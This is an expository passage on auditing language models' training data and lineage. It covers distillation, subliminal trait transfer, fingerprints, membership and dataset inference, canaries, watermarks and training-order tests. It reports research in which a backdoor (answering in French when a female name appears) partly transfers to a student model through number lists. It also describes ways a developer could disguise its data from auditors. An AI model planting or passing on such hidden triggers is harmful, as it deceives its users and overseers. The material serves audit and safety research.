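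Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation copies a suppressed ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English half. In a parallel experiment with 300-million-parameter models, one learned all four arithmetic operations and the other only addition and subtraction. They measured how much of the removed ability remained in a model by fine-tuning it on the removed material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and used the fastest recovery.

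The bilingual model was first trained to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So relearning speed can distinguish models that behave alike but have different histories.

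A developer who wants to remove an ability rarely has a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three standard unlearning methods to the original models and distilled each result into a fresh network, which trained on the same data as the original model for the same number of steps.

One of the methods trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The distillation data included Korean text, but the teacher's predictions for it contained almost no information about the language.

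The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher on which unlearning had worked poorly. It still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was supposed to forget, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to keep. The best arithmetic teacher solved 1.3% of the first set and 80% of the second.

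A fresh student therefore tends not to inherit traces of training that don't show up in its teacher's outputs. Unlearning didn't remove the mark that Korean text had left on the teacher's weights, but the student showed little or no sign of it. An inspector who tested the student could correctly conclude that it had never learned Korean, but would miss that its teacher had.

These results call for caution because the models were very small and had one clearly separate ability to remove. The relearning test also needs a comparison model that never had the ability, which an inspector of a commercial model will seldom have.

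Lee and colleagues also tried a variant called UNDO that uses less compute. The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher, and distillation repairs it. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

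The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88 points lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between quality and resistance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little, since they used 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number in Gemma's original training.

An UNDO student starts from a damaged copy of its teacher's weights rather than from a fresh network, so its lineage may remain visible. When Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods on the small models, the damage consisted mostly of shrinking the old weights, which doesn't change their direction. If the noise and the weights were about the same size before scaling, the student started with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to its teacher. Lee and colleagues don't report how far the repair then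 moved the weights. A model could lose an ability almost completely and still be recognisable as a descendant.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a researcher instructs the teacher to love cats, has it continue lists of random numbers, and discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining replies then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

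Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates the idea. Suppose the model's preference for cats equals *u*, the number it writes equals *u* + *v*, and both weights start at 0. Fine-tuning on cats raises the teacher's *u* to 1, so the teacher now writes 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to write 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the student ends with *u* = *v* = 0.5 and gains half the teacher's preference for cats, even though it trained only on the number.

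If a student starts from different random weights, those weights affect its outputs differently. If the number it writes equals *v* − *u*, training it to write 1 leads to *u* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.5, and its preference for cats falls.

The same reasoning works for a large network if the teacher has moved only slightly from the shared start. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and J the matrix that converts small weight changes into output changes. The outputs then differ by JΔ, and with a squared error the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is:

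Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Most experiments between unrelated models agree with this. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original study a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions, and found no clear increase in any of the six combinations. For example, a Qwen student named the tiger in 8.4% of answers before training on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, and in 2.6% afterwards.

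Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights help a student pick up its teacher's preference but aren't necessary. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Some pairs of these models share starting weights, some share the order of the training data, and some share neither. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control student, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table also gives the median rise in that probability among the students that exceeded every control.

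| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, but the effect between models with different starting weights is usually tiny. Exceptions include one student that gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and data order. In OLMo models, students that shared only the training text with their teacher gained slightly more (3.4 points) than students that shared only the starting weights (2.1 points).

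Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An inspector with the distillation data could look for skewed number frequencies, although it wouldn't be obvious which trait they reflected.

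Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained low-rank adapters but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. The two teams used different models and training methods, so both results may be right for their own setups.

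When a teacher and student share a base model, skills and backdoors can transfer as well as simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. They also partly transferred a backdoor through lists of numbers. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names.

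In another of their experiments, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. When a student learned from the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with none when a student learned from the words alone. Hidden abilities may therefore pass more easily to a developer's own student than to one that an outsider trains on chatbot replies.

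If a student strongly shows a trait that its training data never mentioned, the most likely explanation is that it shares a base model with its teacher. An inspector who has the base model may also be able to identify the trait from the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a method that compares the student's adapter with directions for particular words, which are computed from the base model. The method doesn't need the distillation data. A student trained from a fresh network has no base model to compare with, and its hidden traits will usually be too weak to identify the teacher.

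### Fingerprints planted for the student to copy

An owner who expects distillation can plant a feature that shows up in ordinary answers. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called PROSE. They fine-tune a model so that the last sentence of its answers to maths problems follows one of four secret patterns of meaning. One pattern presents the answer as the outcome of a calculation. The wording can vary, so the answers look normal to a reader.

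To check a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new maths questions, and a program counts the answers that fit a pattern. At least 22 must fit. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 answers each, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95% per answer. To keep the risk of wrongly flagging a model below 1 in 1,000, Sun and colleagues then calculate:

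100 · 0.0295 + √(50 · ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

This assumes that a model's answers are roughly independent and that other unmarked models behave like these three. It also holds only for maths. In a medical version, the same unmarked models matched 6, 7 and 10 times in 100, so by the same method the threshold should be about 35. The marked medical models still scored at least 64 in every test.

In the distillation test, each student learned from 1,000 of the marked teacher's answers, and the share that came from maths questions varied. With no maths answers, none of the student's 100 test answers matched. With 5% (50 maths answers), 57 matched. The count rose to 78 at 10% and 93 at 80%.

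Five rival fingerprints failed at every share. Four depend on special replies to secret questions or conversations, which ordinary distillation data would hardly ever include, so the student had no chance to learn them. Lee and colleagues' students likewise had no chance to learn Korean from a teacher that no longer showed it. The fifth is a preference for certain words in maths answers, but the shift in the students' answers never reached the required significance.

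PROSE doesn't show what happens in a fresh network. Its students must have been pretrained, because a network with random weights couldn't learn to solve maths problems from 1,000 examples. A fresh student trained on far more of the teacher's maths answers would probably learn the pattern too, since the pattern is in the text. But Sun and colleagues did not test that, and they leave open what a developer could do after working out the patterns.

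A match also doesn't prove deliberate copying. If people post a marked model's answers online, another developer may collect them by accident. Here, 50 such examples among 1,000 were enough to produce a match.

Without a planted mark, identifying the teacher is much harder. The test in *TokenPrint* failed to single out even models known to be distilled from DeepSeek. Shared training data also makes models alike, so an accuser would have to show that the suspect resembles the alleged teacher more than other models trained on similar data do. Even then, the usual error rates would cover only chance differences between the models' answers, not the possibility that the suspect had learned from the teacher's text on the web.

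### What a fresh student costs

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 · P · D, its training took:

6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³ = 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The developer now trains a fresh student of the same size on 1.5 trillion tokens. This takes 6.3×10²³ FLOP. The teacher must also process every token, which takes about 2 · P · D, because it only has to make predictions and not adjust any weights. That adds 2.1×10²³ FLOP, for a total of 8.4×10²³, or 13% of the teacher's own training. (Whether a regulator would also count the teacher's training is a separate matter.)

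This is about 2,000 times the compute for fine-tuning the teacher on a billion tokens. If Upstage's 480 chips ran at the speed they would have needed to train Solar Open, the run would take about 53 days. That is a serious expense, but many companies that could never have trained the teacher could afford it.

Distilling into a student of the same size always takes about 8 · P · D FLOP in total. Relative to the teacher's original training, the compute ratio is therefore 4/3 of the token ratio. Distillation takes 44% of the original training compute at 5 trillion tokens and matches it at 11.25 trillion. A smaller student saves less compute than its size suggests, because the teacher still has to run on every token. For a student with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, running the teacher takes three quarters of the total 2.8×10²³ FLOP.

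It is uncertain how well such a student would perform. In Lee and colleagues' small models, restoring a heavily damaged copy to at least 95% of its teacher's performance took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. A fresh student starts from scratch, so a tenth of the data seems too little for it to match its teacher closely.

But those percentages may not carry over to large models. The small bilingual model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total. The 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 214, and its student would still train on 21. The last trillions of tokens probably improved the teacher much less than the first did, so a student trained on a tenth as many tokens could lose less than the small-model results imply.

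## Can evidence about the training data survive a disguise?

A function-preserving transformation can't affect a test that uses only a model's outputs, so the inspector doesn't need to detect or undo the transformation. Most tests for training data are of this kind, because they use only the probabilities that a model gives to tokens.

But many of these tests are weak even on an undisguised model. Retraining, rewritten training text and distillation also change the outputs, so they can weaken the evidence further.

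### Testing a single text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the loss, which is −ln(*p*) averaged over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If every token gets a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. If training on the text raises those probabilities to 0.055, the loss falls to 2.90.

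A low loss alone doesn't show that a text was in the training data, because some texts are easy to predict. Any competent model will predict a weather report better than a poem, whether or not it was trained on either. Researchers therefore compare the loss with a reference, such as another model's loss on the same text, the loss on a slightly altered copy, or the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

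Some early results overstated how well tests could detect training data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined Min-K%, a test that scores only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. On a popular benchmark, it had an AUC of about 0.7. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But the benchmark's members were Wikipedia articles from before 2023, and its non-members were newer ones. When Maini and colleagues used articles that had been randomly divided between the training and validation data of the Pythia models, the AUC was close to 0.5.

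They then replaced the benchmark's supposed members with validation articles, which no Pythia model had trained on. The AUC was 0.7 again, so the test was detecting the age of the articles. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites later work in which a classifier did well on such benchmarks without querying the model.

These failures could mean that the tests were poor or that there was little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to find out which by running LiRA, one of the strongest known methods, at a much larger scale than before. LiRA requires many reference models, each trained on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of the models were trained on any given text. The method then checks whether the target model's loss on that text is more like the losses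 of the models trained on it or those of the other models.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under typical conditions, with one pass through the data and 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. In one experiment, only 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently identified as members were in the training data.

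An inspector of a commercial model usually won't be able to run such a strong test. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per test. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example, 128 training runs of the original length would take 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP, close to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The inspector would also need to know the training data and procedure well enough to imitate them.

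Repetition makes texts easier to detect. The detection AUC was 0.744 for a small model trained twice on half of its data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. With ten passes, the AUC for a larger model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Texts from late in training were also easier to identify than earlier ones, so further training probably hides the earlier data somewhat. However, Hayes and colleagues observed this difference within single training runs, not after fine-tuning.

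### Adding up many weak signals

An author usually wants to know whether a developer used a whole book or archive, not one paragraph. Dataset inference combines the evidence from many texts. In the version by Maini and colleagues, it has three steps:

1. The author supplies published texts that the model may have seen (the suspect set) and comparable texts that it can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts (the held-out set). The inspector splits each set in two.
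2. On the first halves, the inspector computes 52 membership scores for every text and fits a weighted sum that best separates suspect from held-out texts.
3. On the second halves, the inspector applies this weighted sum and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The split matters because a formula with 52 adjustable weights can fit accidental differences in the first halves, and those won't recur in the second.

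Suppose training on a text lowers its combined score by only a tenth of a standard deviation. For single texts, the AUC would be 0.53, which is almost useless. But the uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of texts grows. With *n* texts in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations:

| Texts in each group | Standard error | Expected difference, in standard errors | p-value at that difference |
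|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 7.1 | about 10⁻¹² |

Combining different scores helps too. Nine independent scores, each with a difference of 0.1, would together give a difference of 0.3, and 1,000 texts per group would be enough for a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. The 52 real scores overlap heavily, so combining them helps less than combining 52 independent scores would.

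Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and all 20 sections of the Pile, the text collection used to train them. With 1,000 texts per group, the method distinguished training from validation data in every section (p < 0.1), often with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the sections, about 100 texts were enough. When both groups came from the validation data, the method produced no false positives.

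A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, but each reported value combines ten random splits with this formula:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten results of 0.1 combine to 0.65. To get below 0.1, the ten p-values must average about 0.01.

Adding up weak signals also magnifies every other difference between the two groups. If an author's drafts are slightly less polished than the published versions, and this changes the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the p-values in the table would be the same even if the model had never been trained on the author's work.

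Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily this happens. They shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and ran dataset inference on the other two, which the model had not been trained on. The method wrongly identified one of those two groups as training data, with p = 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and p < 0.001 when they took ten or more.

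Zhao and colleagues explain that every post has its own topic and vocabulary, so even random groups of posts differ. The t-test probably makes this worse, because it treats 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers also warn that an author could deliberately cause a false accusation by supplying held-out texts that don't match the suspect ones.

Their remedy is to train a text generator on the suspect set and use its output as the held-out set. Generated text differs from human text too, so they train two classifiers to tell the sets apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. They count the result as evidence of training only if the classifier with the scores does better. Zhao and colleagues report that this method detected real training data with few false positives.

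Another variant, in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), fits its formula on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. This is feasible for Pythia, whose training data are public, but an inspector of a commercial model seldom has any confirmed members.

### Why a small p-value may not be an error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to the whole approach. They argue that accusing a developer requires knowing how often a model trained without the disputed text would give the same result. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model repeatedly without that text. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company has the data to do this, and it would be too expensive anyway.

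Inspectors usually measure how often their test gives false alarms on other texts the model hasn't seen, but this rate can differ from the chance of a false alarm on the disputed text. Suppose a model trained without the disputed text would have a loss of 0 on it in half of all possible training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen text would be 1. An inspector who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof that a text was in the training data would find no false alarms among the other texts, but would have a 50% chance of wrongly accusing the developer over the disputed one.

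Private drafts don't solve the problem either, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every passage of the books from the training data but keeps the reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about them. The resulting model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version. Under dataset inference, this would count as evidence of training on the books.

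Comparing texts from just before and just after a model's data cutoff avoids most differences in style and topic. But the developer may have last collected texts from the source being tested long before the official cutoff. In that case, the texts from just before the cutoff were never in the training data, even though older ones from the same source were.

I think the objection rules out dataset inference as sole proof in court, but a regulator could still use it as a reason to request a developer's data records. Those records need checking too, since a developer could forge records that omit the disputed text.

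### Proofs with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: random canaries, watermarks and verbatim extraction.

A **canary** is a meaningless random string that an owner hides in a document before publishing it, for instance in the invisible part of a web page. Because the owner picked it at random from a set of possible strings, the inspector can rank all of them by the model's loss. If the model never saw the canary, every string in the set is equally likely to be the one the owner picked. With *N* possible strings, the chance that the real one is among the top *k* is therefore at most:

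*k* / *N*

If the canary ranks in the top 10 of 1,000 strings, the false-positive rate is 1%, whatever data the developer used and however the training went. A meaningless string also has no reviews or fan pages from which the model could learn it indirectly.

A single canary that a model sees once is usually hard to detect, for the same reasons as any other text, but an owner can use many. Suppose 1,000 pages each contain an independent canary, and the AUC for each is only 0.53. The real canaries would then rank on average 47% of the way down their lists, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Over 1,000 pages, that difference is 3.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The calculation is the same as in dataset inference, but here the owner's random choice of canaries guarantees a fair comparison.

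A **watermark** spreads the random choice across the words of a text. In one scheme, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text favours green ones. A model trained on that text tends to favour green words too, and the owner can calculate how often that would happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite detection at a low false-positive rate when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *LexiMark* (2025) marks text by substituting words. In its experiments, dataset inference needed at least 40 records per group to reach p < 0.05 on unmarked text, and fewer on marked text.

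**Verbatim extraction** means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. It doesn't require planting anything in the training data beforehand. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that wasn't trained on the passage would have a negligible chance of producing it, because so many other continuations would be plausible.

Successfully extracting a text is strong evidence that it was in the training data, but most training texts won't pass this test. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified and couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. They estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed extraction is therefore almost no evidence about whether a text was in the data.

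### The order of the training data

The palimpsestic test by Kuditipudi and colleagues compares a suspect model's probabilities with the order of the training examples. It relies on the same principle as a canary, except that the random choice is the developer's own shuffling of the data.

The effect on each example is tiny, and the correlation between position and probability is typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For a correlation *r* over *n* examples, the test statistic is roughly *r* · √*n*. With *r* = 0.01, the statistic is about 3.2 for 100,000 examples (p ≈ 0.0008) and 10 for a million (p ≈ 10⁻²³). Subtracting another model's log-probabilities removes much of the ordinary variation between easy and hard texts, and cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

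The correlation survives most fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned Pythia models, the four with the weakest results all had 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size tested. Fine-tuning hid the order best in the three models with the highest p-values, but it also made them much worse at predicting Pythia's training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the base models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models that had continued pretraining after their first pass through the data. The order of the first pass was still detectable after 544 billion further tokens in one model (p < 10⁻¹⁰) and after 2.3 trillion in the other (p < 10⁻⁴), although the second test required 256 million tokens of queries.

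The test also revealed an apparent error in the public documentation of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A regulator who has a developer's declared data order could check it in the same way.

The test links a model to a specific training run, not to a dataset. A model trained independently on the same texts in a different random order would show no correlation.

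The test is much harder when the inspector has only text that a model wrote. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens even when nobody has altered the model. Another version repeats the last part of the original training with the data in new orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained models. In small models, 320 tokens were enough for p < 0.001, but this version lost its power once the suspect's developer had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

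### Estimating the data from the weights

All of these tests start from a text that somebody suspects was in the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes SELECT, a method meant to approximate the training data from the weights without a suspected text. SELECT subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, so it needs both models. It then searches a large public collection for texts that would together push the base model's weights in the direction of that difference.

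To check the result, they trained a new model on the selected texts, labeled by the fine-tuned model. In sorting news articles into four topics, training on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with about 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the selected texts reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, while the real data reduced it to 2.0.

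The selected texts were useful substitutes for the original data. But in the Llama experiment, they were hardly closer in meaning to the real documents than random texts were, with a distance of 1.329 compared with 1.331. SELECT can therefore suggest what kind of fine-tuning a model received, but it can't show that a particular document was used.

Unlike the output-based tests, SELECT is also vulnerable to function-preserving transformations. If the developer has rotated the fine-tuned model, subtracting the base model's weights gives a meaningless difference until the inspector aligns the two models. If the base model is secret, the inspector cannot compute this difference. Morris and colleagues also assume that the inspector knows the optimizer and the number of training steps.

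### Rewritten training text

A developer can disguise the data before training. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on rewritten versions of protected texts and an inspector tests it with the originals.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 models on Wikipedia articles, either in their original wording or after another language model had rewritten them in a different style. Five standard membership tests had AUCs between 0.971 and 1.000 for models trained on the originals, but between 0.521 and 0.603 for models trained on the rewritten articles.

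The drop is so large partly because the tests started out nearly perfect, which is common only when a model has memorised a small fine-tuning set. Hayes and colleagues found that a text that appears once in pretraining leaves much weaker evidence to begin with.

Li and colleagues recover some of the signal by rewriting the original texts. Their method searches 23 kinds of writing, such as news, instructions and lyrics, for the one most familiar to the suspect model. It then refines the style using the model's own continuations, rewrites both the disputed and the held-out texts in that style, and runs the usual tests. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, this raised the loss test's average AUC from 0.64 to 0.77, and the share of training texts identified at a 5% false-positive rate from 11% to 26%.

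A search for the style that best separates two sets could also create a difference where none exists. To check for this, Li and colleagues ran the search on models that had not trained on the disputed texts in any form. The AUC stayed near 0.5, which suggests the search did not create a false difference. The method still needs a matching held-out set, so the objections to dataset inference apply here too.

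Rewriting the training data probably weakens the sounder proofs as well. A paraphrase need not preserve a random string or a watermark in the word choice, and a model that wasn't trained on the original wording is unlikely to reproduce it. The paraphrase will usually keep the content, but shared content is weak evidence because other people may have written about the same things.

### Distilled image models

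Distilling a model into a fresh network puts another step between the final model and the original data. The clearest evidence about what survives comes from image generators. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise over many steps. Developers often distil them into student models that need only one step.

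Three tests of whether a single image was in the training data did better than chance on the teachers but only about as well as guessing on the students. This held for three image collections and two distillation methods. The students were never trained on the teacher's training images, so nothing in their training would make them respond differently to those images than to similar ones.

As a group, however, the students' pictures were still closer to the teacher's training images than to other images. Li and colleagues measured this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between two sets:

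MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose pictures within each set have an average similarity of 0.50, and the student's pictures have an average similarity of 0.49 to the disputed images and 0.48 to a reference set. MMD² is then 0.02 for the disputed images and 0.04 for the reference set, so the disputed images are closer to the student's pictures. The detector repeats this comparison on many random subsets and reports how often the disputed images are closer.

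Li and colleagues compared two image sets that the teacher had never seen and found that both were almost the same distance from the student's pictures. They also report that detection was reliable when the teacher's training images made up only a minority of the disputed set.

Distillation can therefore remove the evidence about individual images but leave some evidence about the collection. The inspector still needs reference images from the same distribution as the disputed ones, and these are hard to find outside a benchmark. If the disputed photographs all show one city and the reference set doesn't, a student could be closer to the disputed set because the teacher was trained on other pictures of that city.

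### Dataset traits in generated text

Language models also pass on general features of their training data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied public text collections that different teams had filtered from the same web archive. Given a text from one of three similar collections (C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb), a classifier with 160 million parameters identified the source with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

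The differences are in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and they partly survive rewriting. Mansour and Heckel had a language model rephrase texts from C4 and FineWeb, then trained new classifiers to tell the two rephrased datasets apart. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.2% after a sentence-by-sentence rewrite, to 79.5% after a freer one, and to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged special formatting. This is easier than membership inference because the classifier only has to recognise the collection, not a particular text.

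When they trained language models on these collections, a classifier trained on the original texts could also recognise which collection was behind a model's generated text. An inspector could use this to estimate a training mixture. Suppose a classifier is right 88% of the time for both C4 and FineWeb, and it assigns 60% of a model's output to C4. If *s* is the true share of C4-like text, then:

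0.88*s* + 0.12(1 − *s*) = 0.60

This gives *s* ≈ 0.63. The estimate assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on generated text as on the originals and that the model was trained on no other collection. An inspector examining an unknown commercial model can't simply assume that either is true.

Traits in generated text can also come from another model. Mansour and Heckel found that GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to OpenHermes, a public set of prompts, were unusually hard to tell apart. They consider this a hint that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. The resemblance could also arise if both developers fine-tuned on similar answers from elsewhere.

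## Can different training histories end in the same weights?

Several training histories could explain equally well why GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's answers resemble each other, a problem called underdetermination. If two histories can produce the same weights, even an inspector with the complete weights file faces this problem.

### How well evidence can separate two histories

Because training starts from random values, a history makes some weights more probable than others. When an inspector compares history A with history B, the weights bear on the choice only through the likelihood ratio:

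P(weights given A) / P(weights given B)

A ratio of 1 leaves the inspector's odds unchanged. A ratio of 3 triples the odds on A, for example from even odds to 3 to 1.

Suppose a developer claims to have trained on 1 trillion tokens (A), and a regulator suspects 10 trillion (B). The inspector reduces the weights to one measurement with three possible results, and knows from other models how often each result occurs. The figures are invented:

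| Result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance between the two histories is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ · (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. It limits every possible test:

false accusations + misses ≥ 1 − total variation distance = 0.6

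To see why, suppose the inspector accuses the developer whenever the result falls in some set S. The false accusation rate is the probability of S under A, and the miss rate is 1 minus the probability of S under B. The two rates add up to 1 minus the difference between the probability of S under B and under A, and that difference is at most the total variation distance for any S. Accusing only on "high" gives 10% false accusations and 50% misses. Accusing on "medium" as well gives 40% false accusations and 20% misses. Both pairs add up to 60%, the lowest possible total, compared with 100% for a coin toss.

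The complete weights could separate the histories better than one measurement does. If training is fully deterministic, each exactly specified history produces one file, so two histories with different files have a total variation distance of 1. The inspector can rarely use this, because a claim like "trained on 1 trillion tokens" covers a vast number of combinations of texts, orders and seeds. The inspector would have to average over all of them, weighting each by a guess at how plausible it is.

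The calculation also assumes that the developer accepts whatever weights training produces. Suppose the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens but had ten independent versions to choose from. The chance that at least one measures "low" is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. If the developer publishes a "low" version whenever it has one, the likelihood ratio for "low" falls from 3 to 0.6 / 0.89 ≈ 0.67, so a "low" result now counts slightly against the developer.

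A developer who can choose the measured value could match the proportions an honest developer would produce. The total variation distance then drops to 0, and no test based on that measurement does better than chance. An inspector who expects deception should therefore calculate the ratio for the most deceptive version of B, not the average one. Invariant statistics help because they rule out one way of altering the result, but a developer can still alter it through selection or further training.

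Two training histories can be hard to tell apart because they lead to identical weights, to weights that differ only by a symmetry, or to different weights with the same behaviour. The symmetry case matters least to an inspector, because starting with the hidden units in a different order would only have reordered the finished model, and its data, compute and ancestor would have been the same.

### Replacing the data but keeping the weights

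Different data can produce exactly the same update. A very simple model might have a single weight, which is its prediction for every example, so training moves the weight towards the average of each batch. If the weight starts at 0 and each step covers half the distance, a batch containing 2 and 6 moves it to 2, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5, because both average 4. Even an inspector who sees the weight before and after the step can't tell which batch the developer used.

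Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) based an argument about deletion requests on this fact in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Suppose someone withdraws permission to use their data, and the company has to show that its model no longer depends on that data. The company has a log of the original training, which records the weights at each step and the batch used to reach the next step. In the log, it could replace every batch that contains the person's data with another that gives nearly the same update, and leave the saved weights unchanged.

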